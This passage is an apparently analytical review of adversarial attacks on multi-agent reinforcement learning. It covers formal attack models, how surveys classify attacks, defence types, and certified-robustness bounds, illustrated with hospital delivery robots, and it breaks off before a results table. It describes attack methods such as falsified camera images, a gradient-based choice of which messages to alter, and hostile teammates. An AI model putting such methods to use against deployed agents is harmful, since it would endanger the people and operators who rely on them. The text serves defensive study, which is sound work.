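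### One attacked robot, written out

The preprint's two new models extend these attackers to games with several agents. The observation-adversarial POSG, or OA-POSG, has eleven parts:

$$\big(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \{R_i\}, \{v_i\}, \{\Theta_i\}, \{\Delta_i\}, \{\Sigma_i\}\big)$$

The first seven make up an ordinary POSG. The other four describe the attack on each agent $i$. The function $v_i$ alters the observation, and the tempo $\Theta_i$ determines in which states it does so. The magnitude $\Delta_i$ limits the change to any single element of the observation, and the scope $\Sigma_i$ selects the elements that change. The agent then receives

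$$o'_i = \begin{cases} v_i\big(o_i, \Delta_i, \Sigma_i(s)\big) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha \\ o_i & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) > \alpha \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a threshold, which the list of eleven parts omits. Suppose an attacker wants robot 1 to get out of the lift on the wrong floor:

| Part | Value for the hospital |
|---|---|
| $I$ | Robots 1, 2 and 3 |
| $S$ | Positions of robots and parcels; which doors are open; where the lift is |
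| $A_i$ | Six physical actions, each combined with a message |
| $T$ | How the building responds to the three robots' actions |
| $\Omega_i$, $O$ | An image of 64 × 64 brightness values from 0 to 1, plus two received messages; how these depend on the state and actions |
| $R_i$ | 1 for every robot whenever any robot delivers |
| $\Theta_1$, $\alpha$ | $\Theta_1 = 0$ when robot 1 is in the lift and 1 elsewhere; $\alpha = 0.5$ |
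| $\Sigma_1$ | The 100 brightness values that show the floor number |
| $\Delta_1$ | 0.2 |
| $v_1$ | Changes those values so that robot 1 misreads the number |
| $\Theta_2$, $\Theta_3$ | 1 everywhere, so robots 2 and 3 see correctly |

At each attacked step, the attacker can change 100 values by up to 0.2 each, so the change has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2^2} = 2$. If robot 1 spends 10 of its 200 steps in the lift, the length over the whole run is at most about 6.3. An attacker with the same magnitude who could alter the whole image at every step could reach about 181. Comparing two attacks by magnitude alone can therefore be very misleading.

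The four settings can differ from robot to robot. They provide most of the budget that a risk bound needs, but they do not limit the number of attacks. If the lift breaks down with robot 1 inside, the attacker can falsify the floor number until the lift is repaired. A designer could solve this by adding a count of past attacks to the state.

A harder problem is that $v_1$ takes as input only robot 1's own observation, the magnitude and the selected elements. Suppose the attacker can see the whole building and wants to hide robot 2 from robot 1 as they approach the same corner. The tempo and the scope depend on the full state, so the attacker can choose the moment and the pixels according to where robot 2 is. But $v_1$ computes the new brightness values without the full state. A bound proved for this model might not hold against an attacker who coordinates false images across the team.

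The action-robust POSG (AR-POSG) does the same for actions. Each robot has a function $v_i(o_i, a_i, \Delta_i)$ that alters its action, along with a tempo and a magnitude, but no scope. Standen and colleagues saw no need for a model that alters both observations and actions, since a false observation is already a way to change the action. They add that a combined attack might succeed with smaller changes to each.

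### Messages without a channel

Standen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only the OA-POSG and AR-POSG can represent communication perturbation. Neither model represents messages separately. In the OA-POSG, the messages robot 1 receives must be treated as part of its observation, with the scope set so that the attack alters only those elements. This works well for an attacker who intercepts a single link.

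The OA-POSG works less well for a broadcast. An attacker who tampers with robot 2's transmitter sends the same false message to robots 1 and 3. In the OA-POSG, $v_1$ and $v_3$ are separate functions, so the attacker could also tell the two robots different things. A bound proved for that stronger attacker still holds for the weaker one, but it might allow for more damage than the weaker one can do. The AR-POSG can treat the message as part of robot 2's action, so the attacker alters it at its source. But without a scope, the model also lets the attacker alter robot 2's movements.

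The claim that no other model can represent these attacks is also doubtful. The preprint's own tables list Xue and colleagues' defences against communication perturbation under the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds messages to a Dec-POMDP and was not among the eight models compared. Adding messages does not add an attacker, so Xue and colleagues had to supply one by treating the problem as a zero-sum game, but they still had a formal account of the attack before the preprint appeared.

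The argument against the Dec-POMDP has a similar weakness, because separate rewards are necessary only when the attacker takes part as an agent. A shared reward prevents an attacker from being a member of the team, but the attacker who alters observations in an OA-POSG is not a player either. It is a set of functions with no reward. The lift example gives all three robots the same reward, so it is a Dec-POMDP with four attack settings added.

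The 2026 adaptation of the APOSG has much the same structure. Standen and colleagues take eight of its fourteen parts, including an explicit set of messages, from a Dec-POMDP with communication. The other six describe an attacker who alters $k$ of the messages one agent receives, each by a Euclidean distance of at most $\Delta^m$. Separate functions determine the victim, the messages and the time. The tempo is now a probability, so the model needs no threshold.

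In their attack, a white-box attacker makes all three choices with one calculation. For the message from robot $j$ to robot $i$, it adds up how sensitive the attacker's loss function $L$ is to each element of the message:

$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_{\ell} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,\ell}} \right|$$

For each robot, the attacker adds up the $k$ highest message scores. It picks the robot with the largest total and alters those $k$ messages, but only when the total passes a threshold. This was the most effective attack in half of the thirty scenarios tested.

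The experiments also show how much the attacker's budget matters for messages. In one of the two communication systems, each message was a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two different messages were at least 2 apart. Standen and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of 1, so any change it made produced a message that no teammate would send. A receiver could detect this attack by rejecting invalid messages, but it could not detect an attacker with a budget of 2 replacing one valid message with another.

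### Defences and open problems

The preprint sorts defences into seven types. Adversarial training retrains the robots on altered observations or messages, and competitive training trains them against an opponent. Robust learning prepares them for any attack within stated limits, such as a maximum change to the image. Input alteration cleans or filters what the robots receive, while adversarial detection only identifies the attack. Regularisation keeps a policy from fitting its training data too closely. Memory lets a robot use earlier observations, although Standen and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the memory.

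They also record whether a defence operates during training or in use and, if in use, whether it acts before, during or after an attack. They recommend combining defences that work before an attack with others that work during it. Adversarial training alone tends to protect only against the attack used in training.

For 13 of the 28 entries in the preprint's defence tables, the effect on performance is "not evaluated". This is a serious gap for an operator, because a message filter that also blocks genuine warnings could prevent more deliveries than the attacks it stops would. Two entries under robust learning, CARRL and CROP, compute certificates for single agents. The table gives the algorithm each one protects and its effect on performance, but not what it guarantees or the size of attack the guarantee covers. A reader looking for risk bounds would have to go to the original papers.

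The main open problem in the preprint is how an attack on one agent spreads through a team. Standen and colleagues expect cascading failures and suggest that an attacker might do more harm by switching targets during a run, as different agents become important. They also suspect that teams whose members all run the same policy are more vulnerable, and propose comparing teams with shared and individual rewards. The untried attacks they list include white-box malicious communications and communication perturbations aimed at a particular action or state.

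Progress on some of these problems has been slow. In 2026, Standen and colleagues still knew of no published work on the timing of attacks against MARL. They cited four earlier papers on communication perturbation, up from two in the preprint. One of the added papers, by Sun and colleagues in 2023, concerns certified robustness to altered messages.

The preprint also suggests training agents to recover after a bad action, whatever caused it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines both resilience and robustness in cooperative teams.

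*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models the attacker's goal, which the OA-POSG leaves out. In this paper, a cooperative team does not know what its attacker wants. One attacker might want to delay every delivery, for example, and another to keep parcels from a single ward. The paper treats each possible objective as a type of adversary and allows a continuous range of types. It then looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player's policy is a best response given its beliefs about the others, and players update those beliefs from what they observe. The game is built on the Dec-POMDP, which the preprint had rejected as unable to include an attacker.

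## One attack under several taxonomies: agreements, conflicts and omissions

A taxonomy helps an operator look up an attack only if different people would put that attack in the same category. Three attacks on trained agents show how far the surveys meet this condition. The attack in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska et al., 2020) falsifies what one member of a StarCraft II team observes. The attack in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) trains an opponent to beat a fixed victim with odd but legal moves in simulated contests such as sumo. The attack in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) places one hostile agent in a team, where its ordinary moves mislead the rest.

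In the hospital, these would be a false image from robot 1's camera, a rival courier's robot that has learned to make robot 1 stall, and robot 3 working against its own team. The table shows where each attack falls in four taxonomies: those of Ilahi and colleagues; Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023); Standen and colleagues (in their preprint); and Demontis and colleagues. Seven of the twelve entries are the surveys' own. The five in italics are inferences from the surveys' definitions, made where a survey omits the attack or predates it.

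| Attack | Ilahi and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Standen and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False observation (Lin) | State, through observations | Environment, through its features | Observation perturbation | *Change to observations* |
| Trained opponent (Gleave) | State, through the environment | *Environment* | Natural adversarial example | Change to the environment |
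| Hostile teammate (Li) | *State, through the environment* | *Environment* | *Natural adversarial example* | Change to observations |

The inferred entries are probably correct. Lei and colleagues count other cars as part of a self-driving car's environment, so a rival or a hostile teammate belongs there too. Standen and colleagues' natural adversarial examples include the antagonists that Phan and colleagues tested in cooperative teams in 2020, and Li's hostile teammate is much the same.

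Ilahi and colleagues, Standen and colleagues, and Demontis and colleagues all treat the attacks they cover as test-time attacks, so a proof about poisoned training data would not help against those attacks. Standen and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues also agree that Gleave's opponent aims to lower the victim's reward. The surveys disagree about how the attacker reaches the victim.

### What the attacker touches and what the victim sees

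Lei and colleagues describe the StarCraft attack as a perturbation of the agents' observations but classify it under the environment, apparently because the altered features come from the environment. They classify a similar attack on a single agent, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), under the state. A reader searching their survey for attacks on a robot's camera would have to look under both headings.

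Demontis and colleagues' catalogue contains a more serious conflict. They list Gleave's opponent as a change to the environment and Li's hostile teammate as a change to observations, although both attackers only make moves that the rules allow. They define changing the environment as adding objects or introducing malicious agents, which would include Li's attacker. They seem to have classified Gleave's attack by what the attacker does and Li's by what the victims see. They also mark Gleave's attack as sequential but not Li's, even though Li's agent learns a policy for a whole run.

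If robot 3 turns hostile and stops in front of robot 1, robot 1's camera shows this correctly, so the true and received observations are identical. The attack therefore fits within every budget for altered observations. But a bound based on such a budget does not cover it, because the proof assumes that robot 3 follows its usual policy.

In symbols, the two attacks replace different parts of the probability that the three robots choose a given joint action:

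$$\text{false image for robot 1:}\quad \pi_1(a_1 \mid v(o_1))\;\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\;\pi_3(a_3 \mid o_3)$$

$$\text{hostile robot 3:}\quad \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\;\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\;\mu(a_3 \mid o_3)$$

Here $v$ is the function that falsifies the image, and $\mu$ is the attacker's own policy. False images can only make robot 1 do what its policy would do for some image, whereas an attacker who controls robot 1 can make it do anything. So a bound on the team's loss that holds for every hostile policy of robot 1 also covers every false image sent to it, as long as the hostile policy can use everything the attacker knows. The bound may be very loose for false images, though, and a bound for false images does not cover a hostile robot. An operator could use this ordering to see which proofs can stand in for others, but headings such as "observations" and "environment" don't show it.

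Surveys also classify attacks on single agents differently. Buddareddygari and colleagues misled a driving agent with a patterned object in its surroundings. Standen and colleagues classify this as an observation perturbation, and Demontis and colleagues as a change to the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) poisoned both the rewards and how the environment responded to actions. Ilahi and colleagues list that attack under rewards, Lei and colleagues under the environment, and Demontis and colleagues under rewards, actions and states. Anyone who counts attacks by heading to find which component attackers target most will therefore get an answer that depends on the survey.

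### Conflicts over knowledge and names

Ilahi and colleagues classify the StarCraft attack as black-box, while Standen and colleagues classify it as white-box. The attack's two steps may explain the disagreement. Finding the most harmful action takes only trial and error, but forcing the victim to take it involved a gradient-based method, which requires the parameters of the victim's network or of a copy. Keeping the parameters secret gives at least some protection if the white-box label is right, but none if the black-box label is right. The label matters less for a worst-case bound, since a bound that allows the attacker full knowledge covers both cases.

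Standen and colleagues define two models of attacks on actions. The attacker replaces the action in the probabilistic model (PR-MDP) and shifts it in the noisy model (NR-MDP). Lei and colleagues swap these definitions, but Standen's version fits the names better. Lei and colleagues also credit the models to "Chen et al.", although their reference list gives Tessler, Efroni and Mannor. The mix-up could mislead someone choosing a proof, because a robot that can tolerate a slight steering error at every step may still fail if an attacker replaces its steering command at one step in twenty.

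Standen and colleagues make a smaller error in listing the four headings that Ilahi and colleagues use. They give the last one as "agent space", but it is "model space". The wrong name might lead readers to expect hostile agents under that heading.

### Counting the multi-agent entries

Some papers take up several rows in Demontis and colleagues' catalogue because they contain several attacks, so it makes a difference whether one counts rows or papers:

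| What is counted | Single-agent | Multi-agent | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, by row | 42 | 11 | 1 | 54 |
| Attacks, by paper | 35 | 10 | 1 | 46 |
| Defences, by row | 32 | 5 | 0 | 37 |
| Defences, by paper | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 |

Two of the five multi-agent defence rows refer to the same paper, by Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) on cooperative self-driving cars, which appears twice in the reference list. One row lists its technique as regularisation and the other as regularisation with adversarial training.

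Some of the labels are doubtful. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), by Kos and Song, is labelled multi-agent in the attack table and single-agent in the defence table. According to Ilahi and colleagues, Kos and Song attacked a Pong-playing agent trained with a method called A3C. Pong has two players, but the game's own program usually controls the opponent, and Demontis and colleagues say that they count only agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the single-agent label is almost certainly right. The multi-agent label may come from A3C, which trains by running several copies of one learner in parallel, each in its own copy of the game.

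BackdooRL, a backdoor attack that an opponent triggers with its moves, has the same two labels, but here they are consistent. Demontis and colleagues explain that its designers attacked a multi-agent system but tested their defence only on single agents.

Other problems concern what "multi-agent" means. Demontis and colleagues give the label to an attack by Rakhsha and colleagues on a series of learners, each of which may be alone in its environment. They don't give it to an attack in which cars collude against a traffic-light controller, presumably because there is only one controller. Their main table lists the attack by Sun and colleagues as single-agent, but a separate table on driving lists it as multi-agent. According to the text, the attack could work on several agents but was tested on one.

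The catalogue has 11 rows for multi-agent attacks. Leaving out Kos and Song's attack and the one on a series of learners reduces the count to 9. Keeping those two and adding the colluding cars and the entry marked "both" raises it to 13. Multi-agent attacks therefore make up between 17% and 24% of the catalogue, so most of the attacks in it target single agents.

The catalogue is incomplete, though, and its figure for defences is probably too low. Lei and colleagues describe a multi-agent defence from 2019, in which each agent learns as if all the others were working against it. The preprint by Standen and colleagues includes at least three more papers on such defences: one by Phan and colleagues on training with antagonists, and two on filtering messages, by Mitchell and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues' defence table omits all four papers, and adding them would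 double its number of multi-agent defence papers from four to eight. The attack table also omits the StarCraft attack and Xue and colleagues' attacks on messages.

Multi-agent work makes up a larger share of the more recent attack papers in the reference list. Six of the 38 papers from before 2024 have the multi-agent label, compared with four of the eight from 2024 and 2025, and another of those eight covers both settings. Eight papers are too few to measure a trend, and the selection of papers may also have changed, but an operator should not assume that the old proportions still hold.

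The table lists no multi-agent defence against the same kind of attack for at least seven of its 11 multi-agent attack rows. These seven, which include Gleave's opponent, are four training-time attacks and three test-time changes to the environment. All five multi-agent defence rows concern test-time attacks on observations, and one of them also covers attacks on actions.

The "observations" label misleadingly matches Li's hostile teammate to all five defence rows. Demontis and colleagues describe the defences by Wang, Wang and Aouf as protecting against the worst perturbation of an observation, but a hostile robot 3 in plain view does not perturb any observations. A defence that the table omits, in which each agent expects the others to work against it, looks more promising for this case.

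Demontis and colleagues' description of an earlier survey also conflicts with its contents. Their table comparing surveys has a column for single-agent and multi-agent learning, in which they tick Behzadan and Munir but not Standen and colleagues, whom they describe as addressing a narrow subset of multi-agent systems. Yet Standen's preprint covers both settings, and most of the attacks in it are on single agents.

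### Privacy attacks in one survey and not in another

*Towards Safety in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning through Security and Privacy by Design* (Tilbury, Kacsmar and Hoey, 2024) treats security and privacy together as matters for the designer. This is practical because a single design decision can create risks to both. If the hospital robots send their camera images to a central computer for training, an attacker on that link could falsify the images or keep them.

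Demontis and colleagues write $c(x)$ for an attacker who changes some data $x$ and $m(x)$ for one who monitors it, so their notation can show the same channel in both roles. Only one row of their attack table uses $m$, the row for the 2021 policy-copying attack, which is the only privacy attack they found.

Lei and colleagues describe attacks other than the 2021 one that Demontis and colleagues call the only one of its kind. In 2019, Pan and colleagues published an attack that inferred the layout of an environment from a trained agent's behaviour. Prakash and colleagues reconstructed an agent's reward function from its policy.

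Conversely, Lei and colleagues discuss copying models as an attack on deep learning in general and give no reinforcement learning example. The two surveys therefore have no privacy attack in common. An operator who relied on Demontis and colleagues might protect the robots' policy and overlook the map of the building, while one who relied on Lei and colleagues might do the opposite.

Lei and colleagues mark membership inference "No" for reinforcement learning in a table that compares it with other kinds of machine learning. In the text they are more cautious, calling such attacks "hardly used" in reinforcement learning and adding that they might work against cooperative teams. The table also has a "No" for model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself. But Ilahi and colleagues had already described such an attack, by Huai and colleagues in 2020, which alters a trained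 agent's parameters to spoil explanations of its behaviour while leaving its performance intact. A "No" in the table is therefore best read as a gap in the papers surveyed, not as evidence that the attack would fail.

Four of the papers in the privacy half of Lei and colleagues' survey involve several agents, but not all of them are mainly about secrecy. In one, agents add the kind of noise used for differential privacy so that they can learn from advice about slightly different situations. Another addresses a security problem by using noise to limit a malicious agent's influence. Grouping papers by technique is more helpful to a designer who wants to know what the noise can do than to someone who wants to know which information is safe.

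### What the entries leave out

Even a correct entry in any of these taxonomies omits facts that a bound for a team would need, including the number of victims and how the attacker chooses them. Suppose an attacker can falsify the camera of one of three hospital robots at a time. If the attacker cannot switch robots after the first choice, a designer has three cases to examine. If the attacker can switch at each of 200 steps, there are $3^{200}$ possible sequences of victims, or about $2.7 \times 10^{95}$, and the designer needs a proof that covers all of them at once. Standen and colleagues point out that some defences of messages assume the attacker is attacking every agent, and suggest that attacks which switch targets could expose flaws in such defences.

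Ilahi and colleagues report the result of the StarCraft attack as a fall in the team's reward, which also does not show how the harm spread. It would help to compare the attack with a run in which the same agent simply does nothing. Suppose the hospital team loses 6 deliveries when robot 1 stands still in a lay-by, and 10 when an attacker feeds it false images. The additional 4 come from what robot 1 does to the others, such as blocking their way or sending them misleading messages. A working defence for robot 1's camera would address the whole loss. If that defence fails, robots 2 and 3 could still save some of those 4 deliveries by reacting better.

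The division into training-time and test-time attacks assumes that learning stops at some point. Ilahi and colleagues report a suggestion by Gleave and colleagues that operators should freeze a deployed agent's learning, so that an adversary cannot teach it bad behaviour. But Gleave's attacker trains against a fixed policy, which is what a frozen agent has. An agent that keeps learning is harder to train against because its policy changes, but the attacker can poison it. If robot 1 is frozen while robots 2 and 3 continue to learn, an attack on robot 1 is a test-time attack for that robot and may be a training-time attack for its teammates, which learn from how it behaves. Demontis and colleagues record how the victim updates its policy, but not whether its teammates are still updating theirs.

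Collusion has no entry of its own either, although Demontis and colleagues warn that malicious agents in cooperative driving may collude. Two hostile robots can do more than twice the harm of one, for example by blocking both ends of a corridor to trap a third robot, so a bound for one hostile robot cannot simply be doubled to cover two.

The colluding cars also show that an attacker's stated goal gives little information about who is harmed. Demontis and colleagues record the goal as bringing the system to a chosen state, and note in their table on driving that the cars are trying to shorten their journeys. Standen and colleagues classify the attack as reward-based because the attackers maximise their own reward. The traffic-light controller may lose reward as a result, and other drivers may wait longer, but neither entry shows how the loss is divided between them.

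## Guarantees against test-time attacks: from classifiers to teams

Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify image classifiers. Other researchers extended the method first to sequences of decisions and then to several agents. Both extensions needed new proofs, and both weakened the guarantee in calculable ways.

### One image

The method takes a vote among the labels that a classifier $f$ gives to noisy copies of an image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. Suppose $f$ gives label A to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and gives no other label to more than a share $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that A still wins the vote after any alteration shorter than

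$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so $R = 0.64$. An attacker who changes one pixel by up to 163 of its 255 brightness levels therefore cannot change the result.

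The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on the image, and the attacker can only move the centre. The proof must bound how much such a move can reduce A's share. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the share falls most for a classifier whose boundary between A and the other labels is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, an alteration $\delta$ reduces A's share only to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 reduces it from 90% to 61%, and A keeps its majority up to length 0.64.

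The proof works for any $f$, including a robot's policy, but it assumes a single input and an attacker who chooses the alteration without knowing the noise. Cohen and colleagues also showed that proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the classifier than $p_A$ and $p_B$.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to compute a certificate for each ImageNet picture, whereas a vote among 100 noisy copies of the picture took 0.15 seconds. A robot might have time for the vote at every step, but with 100 copies the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. At that rate, a robot making 200 decisions in a run would have no answer for about 24 of them.

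### An attacker who watches each step

The simplest way to use this guarantee for a robot is to certify each action separately. If every action in the run has a certificate, the attack can't change any of them, so the return stays the same. But if one action lacks a certificate, the robot may end up somewhere else, where the certificates for the remaining steps no longer apply to what it sees.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certified the total reward instead, so that unimportant actions may change. In Pong, for example, the agent's moves matter much more when the ball is near its paddle. Their robot (to stay with the hospital) adds one draw of noise to each observation and acts on the result, with no vote. The attacker has a budget $B$ for the whole run, which limits the Euclidean length of all the alterations $\epsilon_t$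 taken together:

$$\sqrt{\|\epsilon_1\|^2 + \|\epsilon_2\|^2 + \dots} \le B$$

The proof for classifiers fails here because the attacker can use this budget unevenly and adapt to what has happened so far. Suppose an attacker slightly falsifies robot 1's reading as it approaches a junction, then watches which way it turns. The turn reveals something about the noise that the robot added. If the noise already pushed the robot the wrong way, the attacker can save the rest of the budget. Otherwise, the attacker can use it all on the next reading. Because the second alteration depends on the first draw of noise, the two noisy readings together no longer form a round cloud around a shifted centre, and the original proof compares only round clouds of the same shape.

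Kumar and colleagues fixed this with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Their argument has three steps:

1. An attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, since one could replace each random choice with whichever option does most harm.
2. Given everything that happened before the last alteration, that alteration is a fixed shift of round noise. For round noise the direction of a shift makes no difference to the worst case, only its length. One can therefore move the last part of the budget into the step before without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the entire budget into the first observation.
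3. An attacker who spends everything on the first observation has nothing left to adapt, so the ordinary lemma applies.

If the smoothed robot achieves some outcome with probability at least $p$ when nobody interferes, then under attack it achieves that outcome with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

This is the formula for a single image, with the budget for the run in place of the length of one alteration. The guarantee covers attackers who adapt and those who don't, though one who adapts may well do more harm to a particular robot. The outcome can be any yes-or-no fact about the run, such as "at least ten deliveries". If the robot makes at least ten deliveries in 95% of noisy runs, and $\sigma$ and $B$ are both 0.5, it still does so in at least 74% of runs under attack.

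The length of the run matters a great deal. Suppose the attacker can alter every observation by 0.05, and that the robot succeeds 95% of the time without an attack however long the run is:

| Steps in the run | Total budget $B$ | Guaranteed chance of success ($\sigma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 800 | 1.41 | 12% |

To keep the same guarantee for a run four times as long, the operator would have to double the noise, and the robot would have to perform just as well despite the extra noise.

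Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. They ran each smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes and computed lower bounds on its average reward at 95% confidence. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the bounds were higher than the rewards undefended agents earned under attack. In a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, they could not produce a useful bound. The formula covers the worst case, a game in which one early alteration affects all later rewards, but each point in Pong starts almost afresh.

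The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a game that attains it exactly. But an operator who could show that one failed delivery hardly affects the next might be able to prove a much stronger guarantee for a long shift in the hospital.

### What a small change in policy can cost

A different approach is to measure how far false observations can change a policy and then to bound the effect on the return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, did this for the SA-MDP, the model in which an attacker falsifies the state the agent sees. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. If $D$ is the greatest distance that an allowed false state can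 cause, their theorem limits the loss of expected return to

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|R| \; D$$

where $\max|R|$ is the largest possible size of a single reward.

The constant is slightly too small. The proof adds two terms, and the first one lacks a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. It averages over the states the agent visits with weights that add up to 1, whereas the weights in a discounted return add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Restoring the factor gives

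$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max|R| \; D$$

The printed bound can fail even in a small example. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, and suppose a robot earns 1 at every step until it makes a wrong move, and −1 from that move onwards. It normally never makes the wrong move, but a false reading causes it with probability 0.01 at each step. The expected return falls from 2 to 1.921, a loss of 0.079, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.060 but is within the corrected bound of 0.080.

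At higher discount factors the correction hardly matters, but the bound becomes very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 0.01$, it is 198 as printed and 200 as corrected. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 100, so the corrected bound is twice the largest possible loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, it equals the whole range of returns. With the hospital's discount factor of 0.95, the same change in policy gives a corrected bound of 8 on a return of at most 20, so the bound is still informative.

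A run under attack is identical to a normal one until the first changed action, so the exact worst case is an environment where that action ends all reward. For example, if a robot earns 1 at every step and the attack gives it a 1% chance per step of falling down a staircase, its expected return with $\gamma = 0.99$ drops from 100 to just under 50. The corrected bound is about four times too high here, but a tiny change in policy can still halve the return. A classifier that misclassifies an extra 1% of pictures loses only one percentage point of accuracy, because one mistake does not affect the next picture.

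Zhang and colleagues used the bound mainly to guide training. They added a penalty for policies whose action probabilities change when the observation changes slightly, and this made three common learning algorithms much more robust in their tests. A bound can guide training even when it is too large to reassure an operator.

Their theorem assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule based only on the current state. For a policy without memory, this does not exclude the strongest attack, because finding the most harmful false states is itself a Markov decision process with the attacker as the agent, and some fixed rule is always optimal in such a process. The assumption matters if the robot remembers earlier readings or the attacker has a budget for the whole run.

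### Whether a best policy exists

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail when an attacker falsifies states. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, and the attacker can make any state look like any other. The policy that earns 100 from each state without an attack earns 0 from each under attack, because the attacker can always make the agent take the wrong action. Choosing by coin toss earns 50 from every state, because the choice does not depend on what the agent observes. Always taking the first action earns 0 from the first state and 100 from the other two. No policy earns 100 from the last two states and more than 0 from the first, so no policy is best from all three.

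A single agent is a team of one, so there is also no general guarantee that a cooperative team under attack has a policy that is best from every state. The problem is milder if the operator specifies where runs begin. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states, always taking the first action earns 67 on average, compared with 50 for the coin toss.

More generally, suppose a team shares one reward, has finitely many states, actions and allowed false observations, and uses policies without memory. The attacker then has only finitely many fixed rules to choose from, and under each rule the team's expected return changes smoothly with its policies. The lowest of these returns therefore changes continuously and reaches a maximum, so some team policy has the best possible worst case for the given start. This argument does not show that an equilibrium exists for agents with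 different rewards, because each agent's best policy then depends on what the others do.

### Ten certificates at once

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extended smoothing to teams in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by adding noise to every agent's observation. They identified two obstacles that do not arise with a single agent: uncertainty accumulates as the number of agents grows, and a change in one agent's action may not affect the team's reward.

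The first obstacle is that confidence falls when certificates for individual robots are combined into a guarantee for the team. Suppose ten robots each have a certificate that is correct with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, all ten certificates are correct with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the errors may be dependent, the guaranteed probability is only at least 50%. The operator can restore 95% confidence for the whole team by requiring 99.5% for each robot, but then fewer robots will pass the certification test.

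Mu and colleagues looked for a less strict method. For each agent they test whether it chooses its favourite action in at least half of the noisy samples. The test produces a p-value, which is small when the evidence for a stable action is strong. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. Suppose four robots have the following p-values and the permitted error is 5%:

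| Robot | p-value | Threshold if the error is split equally | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |

Only robot 1 passes if the error is split equally, whereas robots 1, 2 and 3 pass under Benjamini–Hochberg. However, Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong certificates among those it accepts. If it accepts 100 certificates, about five may be wrong on average. That is acceptable when screening many candidates for further study, but less so if one wrong turn in front of the lift stops the whole team.

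Mu and colleagues also multiply each p-value by an importance factor, which compares the team's estimated return from the agent's current action with the average over the actions it might have taken. An agent whose choice hardly matters gets a factor near zero and passes easily. This weighting undermines the statistics, although it is a sensible way to direct attention. An importance of 0.1 turns a p-value of 0.3, which is weak evidence, into 0.03. If the operator then counts every delivery as 10 points instead of 1, the importance becomes 1 and the p-value returns to 0.3, although the robots behave as before. The usual guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not cover numbers that depend on the units of reward.

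### From actions to the team's reward

The second obstacle remains even if every certificate is correct. Suppose robots 1 and 2 meet in a corridor. The team scores 10 if they choose matching sides and −30 if they don't. They normally match, but an attacker can change each robot's choice with probability 5%. If the attacker ensures that the changes never happen together, the robots mismatch 10% of the time, and the expected score falls from 10 to 6. If the changes are independent, it falls to 6.2. If they always happen together, the robots still match and the score stays at 10. Each robot's choice changes with probability 5% in all three cases, so any bound computed from the robots separately is also the same in all three.

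Mu and colleagues deal with this by searching a tree of possible runs. At each step, every agent whose most frequent action passes the test takes that action. If an agent's most frequent action fails, the search also branches to its second most frequent action. The method reports the lowest total reward it found and the smallest alteration it certified along the way. If rewards are never negative, it can stop exploring a branch once the reward so far exceeds the lowest total found.

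They tested the method on small games with two and four agents, trained with two standard algorithms called VDN and QMIX, and compared the bounds with the results of an actual attack. With the largest noise level they tried, $\sigma = 0.1$, the results were:

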